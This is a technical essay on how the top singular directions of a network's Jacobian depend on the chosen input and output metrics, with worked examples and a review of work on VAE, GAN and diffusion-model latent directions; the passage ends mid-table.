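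For instance, if the model's output is x + y and we want to raise it by 1, the pseudoinverse gives the step (0.5, 0.5) in the original coordinates. If we replace the coordinate x with 10x, it gives a step that converts back to about (0.01, 0.99). Both steps raise the output by 1, so someone training a network can ignore the difference, but it matters for interpreting the direction. Damping, the more common remedy, adds a multiple of the identity matrix to g. As Kristiadi and colleagues point out, the result is no longer the pullback of the metric on outputs.

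### Why a top direction needs a second quadratic form

The expression v^T g v is a quadratic form, a rule that assigns a number to each displacement v. A quadratic form alone has no preferred eigenvectors. In a two-dimensional drawing, the displacements of length one under g form an ellipse, and a given change on the page has the most effect along the ellipse's short axis. But the ellipse has a short axis only because length on the page is measured separately from g. Changing coordinates to x' = g^(1/2) x turns the ellipse into a circle and g into the identity, so no direction is preferred in the new drawing.

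If a second ellipse differs from the first in shape or orientation, no relabelling turns both into circles, and comparing them picks out particular directions. These are the generalized eigenvectors of the previous section, with g as one form and G_in as the other.

The phrase "the top eigenvector of the pullback metric" therefore leaves out the choice of input metric, G_in. The equation gv = λv is the same as gv = λIv, so taking eigenvectors of the matrix g amounts to choosing G_in = I. The pullback metric replaces Euclidean length as the measure of a displacement's effect, but Euclidean length still determines which displacements count as equally large.

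It may seem more consistent to use g for both purposes. If J is injective, g is a valid inner product, and setting G_in = g gives

gv = σ² gv,

so σ = 1 for every v. All singular values are 1 and no direction comes first. This is unavoidable, since each displacement now has, by definition, the length of the output change it causes. If J has a null space, the singular values are 1 on everything outside it, and g doesn't supply a usable unit of length for the null directions.

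Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026) show how easy it is to miss the second form in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*. They object to Euclidean distance between an image model's features because it treats every direction as equally meaningful. They replace it with J^T J, where J is the Jacobian of a decoder that predicts, for example, depth or camera position. They find the eigenvectors of J^T J and accurately describe them as the "ambient directions of greatest decoder sensitivity". "Ambient" means that length in feature space is still Euclidean.

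Their main diagnostic is the top 20 directions' share of the sum of squared singular values. It is 95.6% for a depth decoder probed at layer 2 and 33.4% for the class embedding of another model, DINOv2, at layer 10. These figures depend on the units of the features. In the two-input example, multiplying the first input by 10 raises the top direction's share from 87% to 99.8%. Their figure for a camera position decoder doesn't depend on the units, because the decoder has only nine outputs and 20 directions therefore capture all of its sensitivity under any choice of inner products.

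Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, notes that general linear changes of coordinates distort the eigenvalues of the pullback metric on a language model's last hidden state. He recommends either whitened coordinates, in which the hidden states have the identity as their covariance matrix, or "coordinate-free summaries" such as ratios of eigenvalues. Whitening works because it amounts to choosing a second form, but the summaries help only if the coordinates are already whitened. In the two-input example, multiplying the first input by 10 changes the ratio of the eigenvalues of g from 6.9 to 402.

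### The output metric as a noise model

The pullback metric also requires a choice of G_out, which can be understood as an assumption about noise. Suppose an observer sees f(x) plus Gaussian noise that is independent in each output and has the same standard deviation s everywhere. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, describes how easily the observer can tell x from x + v. For small v, it is approximately |Jv|²/(2s²). The Fisher metric defines squared length as twice the KL divergence for small changes, so on the inputs it is J^T J/s², which is the pullback of the dot product apart from a constant factor.

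Measuring output changes by Euclidean length ranks input directions the same way as assuming equal and independent noise on every output. In an image, a given change in brightness then counts equally in every pixel, whether the pixel shows a face or the background. If the noise instead has covariance matrix N, the metric becomes J^T N^(-1) J, and changes along noisier combinations of outputs count for less.

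Some decoders predict a noise level σ(z) for each output as well as a mean μ(z). For these, *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) gives the Fisher metric as

J_μ^T diag(1/σ²) J_μ + J_σ^T diag(2/σ²) J_σ.

The first term divides each change in the mean by the noise level, and the second adds the effect of changing the noise level. A change of 0.1 in one output's mean has length 2 where the noise level is 0.05, but 0.2 where it is 0.5. Arvanitidis and colleagues describe an older metric for the same decoders, J_μ^T J_μ + J_σ^T J_σ, which gives that change a length of 0.1 in both places. They call the Fisher geometry a modelling decision, since it follows from the chosen probability distribution and does not change with the data.

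The output metric matters more in some cases than in others. When Bond and colleagues replaced Euclidean length with a metric suited to rotations for the camera decoder, the ranking of image patches by importance barely changed (rank correlation 0.995). This is reassuring for the decoder they tested, but it has only nine outputs, so the rankings had less room to differ than they would with an image or a vocabulary as the output.

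### Probabilities and Chentsov's theorem

A classifier or language model outputs probabilities, so its noise model is already part of the network. If the probabilities pᵢ change by small amounts dpᵢ, the squared length of the change under the Fisher metric is the sum of dpᵢ²/pᵢ. With two possible outcomes, raising the probability of one by 0.01 has length 0.02 if that probability starts at 0.5, and about 0.1 if it starts at 0.01. The dot product on probabilities gives both changes the same length. The dot product on logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities, gives different lengths from both of these metrics. It also assigns a positive length to adding the same constant to every logit, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

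For a language model whose last step is p = softmax(Wh + b), Zhang derives the pullback of the Fisher metric to the hidden state h:

g = W^T (diag(p) − pp^T) W.

The rank of the pullback metric g is at most the smaller of the hidden dimension and the vocabulary size minus one. The vocabulary size is usually much larger than the hidden dimension, so g can have full rank, although its eigenvalues can differ greatly. To use the Fisher metric on the output probabilities with an ordinary SVD routine, one can differentiate 2√pᵢ instead of pᵢ, because the squared change in 2√pᵢ is dpᵢ²/pᵢ.

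The main argument for the Fisher metric is Nikolai Chentsov's uniqueness theorem. Suppose we split the outcome "dog", with probability p, into "dog and heads" and "dog and tails" by tossing a fair coin. The coin carries no information about the model, so the split should not change how easy two models are to distinguish. Under the Fisher metric, the squared length dp²/p becomes two terms of (dp/2)²/(p/2), which sum to dp²/p, so it is unchanged. Under the dot product, the squared length falls from dp² to dp²/2.

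*Invariant metric under deformed Markov embeddings with overlapped supports* (2019) states the theorem in terms of splits like this one, called Markov embeddings. Only one family of metrics, with one metric for each number of outcomes, is unchanged by these embeddings. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) gives the equivalent form with sufficient statistics, which are summaries that lose no information about which distribution in the model produced the data. For example, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for a series of tosses of the same coin. In this form, the Fisher metric is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that is defined for all models with finitely many outcomes and is invariant under every sufficient statistic.

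The assumptions restrict what the theorem can justify:

- All probabilities must be positive. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) notes that the formula for the metric is well defined only in that case.
- The invariance has to hold across models with different numbers of outcomes. If we fix one vocabulary and require only that renaming its tokens make no difference, many other metrics qualify, including the dot product on probabilities.
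- The original theorem covers only finite sets of outcomes. Dowty reviews extensions to continuous data and observes that they leave open whether an individual model might have some other natural metric. He proves a version for exponential families, a class that includes the Gaussian distributions, using invariance under repeated independent sampling, invariance under those families' standard sufficient statistics, and a mild continuity condition.

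The invariance is also not always desirable, because lengths then don't depend on the outcomes' meanings. If "automobile" and "banana" are equally probable, moving a little probability from "car" to either of them has the same length. A researcher interested in what a text means might reasonably want the move to "automobile" to be shorter.

Even where the theorem applies, it provides a metric on the output but not on the input. Pulling the Fisher metric back to a hidden state gives a quadratic form there, but the top direction of that form still depends on the metric used to measure the size of changes to the hidden state.

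### Candidates for the second form

The second form has to specify which input changes count as equally large, and there are several ways to base that choice on something other than the current coordinates.

The inverse covariance of the data measures a change relative to how much the data varies. If C is the covariance matrix of the inputs or activations and the coordinates are uncorrelated, G_in = C^(-1) gives length one to a change of one standard deviation along any coordinate. The inverse of a prior covariance instead uses the variation that a model assumes in advance. Many generators draw their latent codes from a Gaussian distribution with identity covariance, so the inverse prior covariance is also the identity, and the corresponding metric is the dot product. This gives a reason to use the dot product for the initial latent code, but not for activations later in the network.

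Another network's pullback is a third possibility. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino summarize the comparison with the number 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max), where the λ's are the generalized eigenvalues of the two pullback metrics. It is zero when the metrics differ only by a constant factor. They remark that replacing the second metric with the identity gives back the ordinary eigenvalue problem, so an ordinary SVD can be thought of as a comparison with a network that simply copies its input. (A later section describes a test on human vision that compares two vision models.)

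The table applies these choices to the Jacobian with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), keeping the dot product on the outputs. The data in the table's second row are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The other network, in the table's third row, has a Jacobian with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| Second form (G_in) | Top direction | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (0.53, 0.85) | 1.62, 0.62 |
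| Inverse data covariance | (1.00, 0.07) | 2.07, 0.48 |
| Another network's pullback | (0.36, −0.93) | 1.62, 0.62 |
| The pullback metric itself | None | 1, 1 |

The first and third rows have the same singular values but quite different top directions. The top direction is the change with the most effect relative to its Euclidean length, its rarity in the data, or its effect on another network, depending on the row.

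### Inverse covariances in both spaces

Suppose both metrics are inverse covariances, where C is the covariance of the inputs and N is the covariance of the output noise. If x' = Ax and y' = By, the covariances become ACA^T and BNB^T. Their inverses are A^(-T) C^(-1) A^(-1) and B^(-T) N^(-1) B^(-1), as the conversion rules for metrics in the previous section require. Someone who measures both covariances in the new coordinates therefore gets the correct metrics without knowing A or B, and the singular values stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates in either space.

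These singular values also have a meaning in terms of information. Take a linear Gaussian channel, y = Jx + n, where x has covariance C and the independent noise n has covariance N. If we use the right singular vectors as axes for the inputs and the left ones as axes for the outputs, the channel splits into separate channels yᵢ = σᵢxᵢ + nᵢ, in which xᵢ and nᵢ both have variance 1. The variance of yᵢ is 1 + σᵢ² before we know xᵢ and 1 afterwards. For Gaussian variables, the information that yᵢ carries about xᵢ is half the logarithm of this ratio. Adding up the channels gives

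I = ½ Σ log(1 + σᵢ²).

For the data in the table, with unit noise on each output, the squared singular values are 4.27 and 0.23, and the information is 0.94 nats, or 1.35 bits. Signal and noise have equal variance when a singular value is 1, so the threshold for counting "effective" directions need not be arbitrary.

Atmospheric scientists use this construction to estimate quantities such as emissions from satellite measurements. Bousserez and Henze (2016), in *Optimal and Scalable Methods to Approximate the Solutions of Large-Scale Bayesian Problems*, start from a prior covariance for the unknown quantities and an error covariance for the observations. They measure information by the "degrees of freedom for signal", the number of quantities that the observations constrain independently, which equals the sum of σᵢ²/(1 + σᵢ²) over the singular values σᵢ. In the example, the two directions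 contribute 0.81 and 0.19. They find that the k leading singular directions give the k-dimensional projection of the problem that retains the most degrees of freedom. Here "top direction" means the direction about which the observations provide the most information.

The drawback is that the result depends on the data and noise model as well as the network. In the example, swapping the two standard deviations, so that the first input has 0.5 and the second has 2, changes the top direction from (1.00, 0.07) to (0.03, 1.00), although J is the same. Directions in which the data hardly vary move down the ranking, even if the network responds strongly to them. This is useful for describing typical behaviour but not for finding unusual inputs that make the network fail.

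The noise covariance N is harder to justify, because most networks compute their activations without any noise. The analyst has to choose N, and halving the assumed standard deviation doubles every singular value. As the noise shrinks to zero, the information grows without limit. Replacing N with the covariance of the network's own outputs, which is JCJ^T for a linear network, gives G_out = (JCJ^T)^(-1). If J is invertible, this makes every singular value 1, just as choosing G_in = g did. In a nonlinear network the values would differ from 1, but only because the response at one point differs from the response across the data as a whole.

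Two further limits apply even with a good noise model. Covariances follow the conversion rule only for linear relabellings, so a nonlinear one, such as taking the logarithm of an activation, can change the result. C is also hard to estimate in large spaces. A latent code of 65,536 numbers needs more than 65,536 samples before its sample covariance has an inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity, which brings back the dot product in the directions where the data provide the least information.

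## Latent directions in autoencoders and GANs

Researchers first studied these Jacobians in image generators between 2017 and 2021, using variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs). Diffusion models are now more common for image generation, but many still use a VAE decoder to produce the final image. Some of the early work computed shortest paths between latent codes, which requires only an output metric. The rest looked for directions, which also requires an input metric, and used Euclidean length as that metric.

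### Decoders and generators as maps

A VAE trains two networks together, an encoder that turns an image into a latent code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes the codes towards a fixed distribution called the prior, usually the standard normal distribution, in which the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A GAN has no encoder. Its generator turns random codes, usually drawn from the same normal distribution, into images. A second network learns to distinguish those images from real ones, and training adjusts the generator to make that task as hard as possible.

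A trained decoder or generator is a function from a code to an image. For a code of 32 numbers and a 64 × 64 colour image, its Jacobian J has 32 columns and 12,288 rows. In StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces, a mapping network turns the random code z into an intermediate code w, and a synthesis network turns w into an image. Both codes have 512 numbers, and researchers call their spaces Z and W.

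### Shortest paths between codes

*Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) pulls the dot product on pixels back through a VAE decoder. The decoder predicts a mean and a noise level for each pixel. Averaging over the noise gives the metric J_μ^T J_μ + J_σ^T J_σ, which is compared with the Fisher metric in the previous section.

Finding a shortest path between two codes requires no latent inner product, because the endpoints are given and the only quantity to minimize is the length of the decoded curve. In *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017) replace the path with a chain of codes and minimize the sum of squared distances between consecutive decoded images. Gradient descent on that sum does use a latent inner product, since it treats sensitivities as latent displacements, but this affects only how the search reaches a solution.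 To save time, Shao and colleagues replaced the transpose of the decoder's Jacobian with the encoder's Jacobian, and they note that the search still stops at the same paths.

They also carried directions of change from one image to another, using an SVD of J at each step. The program uses the left singular vectors only as a basis for the image changes that the decoder can produce. These changes form the range of J, which does not depend on the latent inner product.

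The two papers' results differ on how much the pullback metric matters. Arvanitidis and colleagues grouped handwritten digits by the distances between their codes. With the pullback metric instead of Euclidean distance, the F-measure, a standard accuracy score, rose from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9. Shao and colleagues found almost no difference on photographs of faces and house numbers. The shortest path was about 35% shorter than the decoded straight line on a synthetic saddle-shaped surface, but the two were close in length on the photographs. A score for how well distances matched the labelled groups was 0.778 with path length and 0.764 with Euclidean distance for faces, and 0.902 with both for house numbers.

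The noise term probably explains much of the disagreement. Shao and colleagues used only a deterministic decoder. Arvanitidis and colleagues included the noise level, and they replaced the usual network for predicting it with one that predicts more noise farther from the training data. This makes distances around the data long, so shortest paths stay inside. *Learning Riemannian Manifolds for Geodesic Motion Skills* (2021) reports an argument by Hauberg that dropping the noise term leaves an almost flat geometry. The gain in clustering therefore depends partly on a noise model that the researchers designed.

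Even when the latent geometry is flat, equal steps in different directions can change the image by different amounts. For example, if a linear decoder has singular values of 100 and 1, every straight line between codes is a shortest path, but a step along the first singular vector changes the image 100 times as much as an equal step along the second. Tests of path length therefore cannot show whether Euclidean length is a good input metric for finding singular vectors.

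Later work has mostly improved the calculation or changed the output metric. *GEORCE* (2025) finds shortest paths for VAE decoders significantly faster than the methods it was tested against, using the same J^T J. *Learning Riemannian Manifolds for Geodesic Motion Skills* describes hand-designed output metrics that lengthen paths through chosen regions of the output space, so that the shortest paths avoid them.

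### Directions from the Jacobian of a GAN

*A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (Ramesh, Choi and LeCun, 2018) uses the singular vectors of the Jacobian of a whole GAN generator. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) does the same but measures the distance between images with LPIPS instead of pixel distance. LPIPS compares two images by their activations in the first few layers of a vision network, and approximates human judgements of similarity. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses the singular vectors of the Jacobian of StyleGAN2's mapping network alone.

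| Work | Map | G_in | G_out | Directions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | Latent code to pixels | Euclidean | Euclidean on pixels | Right singular vectors |
| Choi and colleagues | z to w | Euclidean on Z | Euclidean on W | Left singular vectors, in W |
| Wang and Ponce | Latent code to image | Euclidean | LPIPS | Right singular vectors |

Ramesh and colleagues traced curved paths by taking a small step along the k-th singular vector, recomputing it at the new code, and repeating. They judged the resulting images by eye. Along most paths, only one or two attributes changed at a time, such as the camera angle in a bedroom. But singular vectors of the same rank could change different attributes at different starting points. Following the first singular vector from four different faces changed head angle, apparent gender, hair length and hair colour, respectively.

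They then trained GANs with a penalty that aligns the leading singular vectors with the coordinate axes, so that each coordinate controls a separate attribute. With images of simple shapes, these GANs scored 92.3 out of 100 on a standard test of this property. InfoGAN, an earlier GAN designed for the same purpose, scored 73.5, and β-VAE, a VAE with a stronger penalty for deviating from the prior, scored 99.2.

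*Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021) uses a related penalty to make the output changes caused by different latent coordinates orthogonal. This condition depends on the output metric and the choice of latent axes, but not on how lengths are measured in latent space. Rescaling one coordinate multiplies one column of J by a constant, so the columns stay orthogonal, but mixing coordinates generally makes them non-orthogonal.

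Choi and colleagues looked for directions that stay within the region of W that the mapping network produces. They prove that the left singular vectors of the network's Jacobian, J, are the principal components of w when z varies by a small amount of standard normal noise. This noise gives w a covariance proportional to JJ^T, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of J. The calculation doesn't use image distance, so w varies a lot along a high-ranked direction, but the image may not change much.

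To test the directions, they moved 10,000 codes by increasing distances in W and used a measure called FID to compare the statistics of the resulting images with those of real ones. For large moves, GANSpace and SeFa, which use the same directions everywhere in W, produced badly degraded images, while the singular vectors gave much better scores. This supports the claim that moving along the singular vectors keeps codes within the usual region. The evidence that they also separate attributes better consists of example images.

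Wang and Ponce found that in seven kinds of image GAN, the eigenvalues of the pullback metric, which are the squared singular values, spanned five to ten orders of magnitude. In BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, the top directions of the noise code changed which way an animal's head faced and how near and large it was, while lower ones changed the background, shading or subtle details.

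They also showed images from four generators to 185 people. Participants saw a change in 93.5% of cases for the top ten directions, 89.8% for random directions outside the top 15, and 48.5% for the bottom ten, even though the steps along the top directions were five to ten times shorter. On nine-point scales, participants rated the changes along the top directions as slightly more consistent from image to image than those along the random ones (6.7 against 6.4). They also found them easier to describe than changes along the bottom ten (a difficulty of 4.9 against 5.7), but no easier than those along the random ones (4.8).

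### Pixel distance and perceptual distance

Wang and Ponce checked whether their results depended on LPIPS. They recomputed the pullback metric at 100 random codes in each of three image GANs, replacing LPIPS first with mean squared pixel error and then with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. The entries of the resulting matrices had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with those from LPIPS.

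They took the eigenvectors found with one distance, measured how much these vectors stretched under a second distance, and correlated the results with the second distance's own eigenvalues. They chose this over comparing the angles between singular vectors because vectors with similar singular values easily mix. The average correlations were about 0.99 or higher, so the three distances agree closely on which directions change an image a lot and which change it little. The test could still miss a large rotation among directions with similar singular values, such as the first and second.

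The agreement was weaker for sound. For a GAN that generates piano recordings, the metrics from raw waveforms and from spectrograms (which show the strength of each pitch over time) had a correlation of only 0.53. It took 17 of the 100 directions to account for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues with waveforms, but only two with spectrograms.

Wang and Ponce suggest that the layers of an image generator affect the result more than the image distance does. A small calculation supports this. Let J stretch two orthogonal directions by 10 and 1, and let G be the inner product with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Replacing the dot product with G turns the top singular vector by about 3 degrees if G is the output metric and by about 27 degrees if G is the input metric. As the gap between the singular values widens, the first angle shrinks towards zero, while the second stays near 27 degrees. We should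 therefore expect different image distances to give similar directions when a few singular values dominate, but this agreement is not evidence that the directions would stay the same under a different latent metric.

### Fine detail in VAE decoders

Latent diffusion systems run the diffusion process on a VAE's codes and then decode the result. In *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025) studied the decoders of such systems to learn which training images a diffusion model memorizes. They measured output changes by Euclidean distance in pixel space, and defined a code's distortion as the sum of the logarithms of the 20 largest singular values of the decoder's Jacobian at that code. Attacks that guess whether an image was in the training set succeeded more often for images whose codes had high distortion.

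They also report that large singular values "appear to correspond" to fine, high-frequency changes in the pixels. Their numerical evidence concerns whole images rather than individual directions. The correlation between distortion and the amount of high-frequency detail in an image was 0.72 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, and 0.64 on ImageNet, a larger and more varied set, but −0.29 on CelebA, a set of aligned faces. A direct test would measure the frequencies in the left singular vectors, which are the pixel changes.

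The pixel metric could explain part of this pattern, because small movements of fine texture produce large pixel distances. If a change in the latent code shifts a striped texture slightly sideways, each pixel changes in proportion to the number of stripes across the image. Doubling the number of stripes therefore quadruples the squared pixel distance, although a viewer may hardly notice the shift in either case.

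Pixel distance can also rank coarse changes highly. In the image GANs, it gave nearly the same metric as LPIPS, and the top directions included changes such as which way a head faces. The form of the code may account for some of the difference. BigGAN uses one vector for the whole image, whereas the VAE that Rao and colleagues used for ImageNet has a 32 × 32 grid of codes, one for each patch of 8 × 8 pixels, so local changes are easier to make in the VAE. Recomputing the VAE decoder's singular vectors with LPIPS would help separate the effect of the metric from that of the decoder. The outcome may differ from the GAN results, because the output metric matters more when singular values are close together.

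### When the prior justifies Euclidean length

The previous section's argument for the dot product was that a standard normal prior has the identity as its inverse covariance. This argument is strongest for the random code z of a GAN, which is actually drawn from that distribution. Linear changes of coordinates do not weaken it, because only rotations and reflections keep the covariance equal to the identity, and those preserve the dot product.

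Nonlinear changes to the codes can preserve the prior without preserving the dot product. For example, a code of two numbers at distance r from the origin can be rotated about the origin by an angle of r²/2. The distribution of codes stays the same because it is rotationally symmetric and each ring of codes only rotates. But nearby rings rotate by different amounts, which shears small displacements. If a generator stretched all directions equally at r = 1, its singular values there would be in the ratio 1.62 to 0.62 after this change, so it would have a top direction while still producing the same distribution of images. The prior therefore justifies Euclidean length for a particular generator with its codes as given, but the distribution of images alone does not determine the singular vectors.

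With VAEs, the justification also depends on how strongly training enforces the prior. Rao and colleagues weighted that part of the training objective by 10⁻² for CIFAR-10 and 10⁻³ for CelebA. For ImageNet, they used the ready-made Stable Diffusion VAE, which has a weight of 10⁻⁶, so the prior has little influence on its codes, and their covariance needs to be measured. A VAE's encoder gives a small distribution of codes for each image rather than a single code. *A Geometric Perspective on Variational Autoencoders* (2022) builds another latent metric from the covariances of these distributions and uses it to generate new samples.

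BigGAN's input joins 128 random numbers to a learned vector of 128 numbers that represents the type of object. Wang and Ponce analysed the two halves separately and together. In the combined analysis, the scale of the learned half affects whether a change of pose ranks above a change of object, and the random half's prior provides no basis for choosing that scale.

StyleGAN2's learned mapping network produces the intermediate code w and determines its distribution. One could multiply w by any invertible matrix and undo this at the start of the synthesis network without changing any image. The choice between Z and W also strongly affects the results. In one StyleGAN2 face generator, Wang and Ponce found that 7 of the 512 directions in Z accounted for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, compared with 153 in W. They used the same generator and image distance in both cases and changed only the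 space in which they measured unit length.

Part of the difference may come from StyleGAN2's training, which includes a term that encourages equal steps in W to change the image by equal amounts. If this succeeded completely, all the singular values in W would be equal and there would be no top direction. Wang and Ponce explain that the term has a limited effect because it measures image change along random directions, and the change along each one averages over so many eigenvalues that even a very skewed spectrum looks fairly uniform.

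The prior on z can still provide a metric for W. If F is the mapping network's Jacobian, small Gaussian variations in z give w a covariance proportional to FF^T. Setting G_in = (FF^T)^(-1) in W gives the same image changes as a Euclidean search in Z. But Choi and colleagues found that most of F's singular values are close to zero, which makes the inverse unstable, so it is easier to search in Z and multiply the directions found there by F. Researchers often prefer W anyway because its directions tend to separate attributes better than those in Z. This is a practical reason to use W's own coordinates, but the advantage has to be tested for each generator.

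## Latent directions in diffusion models

A GAN turns a latent code into an image in one pass, but a diffusion model makes many passes through the same network, so a researcher has to choose a timestep as well as a map to differentiate. Two methods from 2023 use maps that start or end at h-space, the activations at the bottleneck of the U-Net, and work from late 2026 still builds on them. Both methods use Euclidean length at each end of the map, which is easier to justify for noisy images than for h-space.

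### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training teaches the network to recognize noise. It takes a clean image x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise n, whose entries are independent and have variance 1:

x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) n.

As the time step t rises from 0 to T, α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so x_T is nearly pure noise. The network predicts n from x_t and t, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

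Generation starts from random noise x_T and works back to t = 0. At each step, the network's noise prediction ε gives an estimate of the clean image, (x_t − √(1 − α_t) ε)/√α_t. The program mixes this estimate with slightly less of the predicted noise than x_t contained to get the next, cleaner x_t. DDIM, the deterministic version, adds no new randomness, so x_T alone determines the image. Running the same steps backwards (DDIM inversion) turns a real photograph into noise from which the model can reproduce it almost exactly. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image system, works on VAE codes, so its x_t is a noisy code.

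The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image while adding channels, and the second half expands it again. Skip connections carry detail from the first half straight to the second. In the face model that Haas and colleagues use, x_t has 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 numbers and the bottleneck h has 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768. When they swapped h between two generated faces and kept the noise the same, high-level features such as gender switched between the faces, but the backgrounds did not. So h carries much of an image's meaning but does not fully determine the image.

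*Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) introduced h-space as a place to edit images. Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a caption, to find a change Δh that made a face smile. The same Δh made other faces smile too. Multiplying Δh by a number changed the strength of the smile, a negative number reversed it, and adding the Δh for another attribute changed both attributes. They call these effects of scaling and addition linearity, and demonstrate them with example images.

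### From singular vectors to edited images

Park and colleagues look for directions in the noisy image x_t, using h only to measure their effect. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run DDIM inversion on an image to get its noise x_T.
2. Denoise x_T as usual, down to a chosen time step t.
3. Find the leading right singular vectors of J, the Jacobian of the map from x_t to h. They use subspace iteration and usually keep 50 vectors.
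4. Move x_t along one of these vectors.
5. Finish denoising.

The edit needs no labels or extra training, and it changes x_t at only one time step. Simply adding a multiple of the singular vector v sometimes gave noisy pictures, so for step 4 they use what they call x-space guidance:

x̃_t = x_t + γ[ε(x_t + v) − ε(x_t)].

Here γ sets the strength of the edit. The vector v has length one, which is small compared with the length of a noisy image of 196,608 numbers (about 440), so the bracketed term is approximately the Jacobian of the noise prediction applied to v. The edit therefore moves the image along this product, which may point in a different direction from v.

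Park and colleagues report that this gives edits similar to those from plain addition but with better fidelity, especially at t = 0.6T, and that they do not know why. Near t = T, x_t is almost all noise, so a good prediction of the noise is nearly x_t and the bracket is nearly v. The bracket can differ more from v once the image contributes more to x_t, which may be why the choice between the two methods matters more at 0.6T. The edited pictures are therefore a less direct test of the singular vectors later in the process.

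To reuse a direction v on a second image, the method replaces v with its left singular vector u in h-space. It projects u onto the span of the second image's 50 leading left singular vectors, then finds a change in the second noisy image that produces the projected vector. The projection depends on the dot product in h-space. The final step depends on the dot product in x-space, because many different changes would produce the same vector in h and the method selects the one with the smallest Euclidean length by restricting the change to the span of the right singular vectors. In a model with 196,608 inputs and 32,768 outputs, J sends at least 163,840 independent directions to zero.

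### What the experiments found

Park and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion and models trained on faces, animals, flowers, buildings and other images. They named the changed attributes in the edited pictures by hand. Edits at t = T changed coarse attributes such as age or species, while edits at 0.6T changed finer ones such as facial expression or the colour of an animal's nose. In Stable Diffusion, J also depends on the text prompt. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions they show gave an animal lion-like features.

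Their comparison with random directions is more informative than the edits alone. Moving x_t along a random vector degraded the picture. When they first projected the random vector onto the span of the 50 leading singular vectors, the move produced a recognizable change, such as a new pose, without distortion. The projection removes almost all of the random vector, since a random vector in 196,608 dimensions has only about 1.6% of its length in a given 50-dimensional subspace. The comparison suggests that the subspace is useful, but not that the individual singular vectors are better than other directions within it.

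They also found that the singular vectors contain mostly low spatial frequencies near t = T, the start of generation, and more high frequencies later. This agrees with earlier evidence that diffusion models generate coarse structure before detail.

The comparison between images used 15 samples and measured the distance between the subspaces of h-space spanned by each sample's 50 leading left singular vectors. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squares of the 50 principal angles, in radians. It is zero for identical subspaces and about 11.1 when every angle is a right angle. The average distance was smallest at t = T and grew as the noise decreased. Transferring directions between images worked well at t = T and poorly at t = 0.6T.

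The experiment on text prompts used 50 randomly chosen captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Captions with more similar meanings, as measured by CLIP, gave more similar subspaces. This relationship was strongest early in generation. After about t = 0.7T, the subspaces for different captions moved closer together, which suggests that the prompt had less influence on the leading directions.

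Some of the edits failed. One that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, which Park and colleagues attribute to the rarity of bearded women in the training data. In Stable Diffusion, some directions changed the picture abruptly instead of gradually, and edits at t = T caused drastic changes except in landscapes. Prompts that described a pose sometimes changed the subject's identity, and turning a giraffe into a tiger gave poor results because their shapes differ so much. A large singular value guarantees a strong response to a small change, but not that the response involves one attribute or stays gradual over a larger change.

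### Euclidean length for noisy images

Park and colleagues write that the inner product for noisy images is "definitely not a Euclidean metric", but their search still uses the dot product there to decide which vectors have length one.

Requiring later vectors to be orthogonal to earlier ones adds no further assumption, because requiring orthogonality under the pullback metric instead would select the same vectors. The definition assumes a Euclidean metric on noisy images only when it requires the vectors to have unit length.

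*Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, an earlier paper by the same group (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), offers evidence that the space of noisy images is curved. The group joined 50 random pairs of images by three kinds of path and added up the angles between neighbouring subspaces along each path. The total averaged 10.29 along straight lines, 7.69 along spherical arcs, and 5.98 along paths that repeatedly follow a transported direction.

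The straight lines may also have scored poorly for another reason. If the two endpoints are independent and close to pure noise, the midpoint has only about 71% of their length. Noisy images of that length almost never occur in training, so the network may behave oddly there even if the space is flat.

Curvature does not determine which inner product to use. Curvature describes how the inner product varies from point to point, while the singular vectors at a noisy image depend only on the inner product at that image. Finding them requires a specific matrix G_in there, whether the space is curved or flat.

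The best defence of the dot product comes from the noise. If the clean images have covariance C₀, the noisy ones have covariance

C_t = α_t C₀ + (1 − α_t) I.

At t = T, α_t is close to zero and C_t is close to the identity, so the metric given by the inverse covariance, one of the earlier candidates for an input metric, is nearly the dot product. The same argument applies to the random code of a GAN.

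The argument weakens as the noise decreases. The table gives an example for 256 × 256 colour images with pixel values from −1 to 1, assuming that their average brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2. It lists the standard deviation of x_t along two unit vectors, under the usual linear noise schedule of 1,000 steps. One vector brightens every pixel equally, and the other is a fine pattern that hardly occurs in clean images.

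| Time step | α_t | Uniform brightness | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.00004 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.8T | 0.0015 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.6T | 0.026 | 14.3 | 1.0 |

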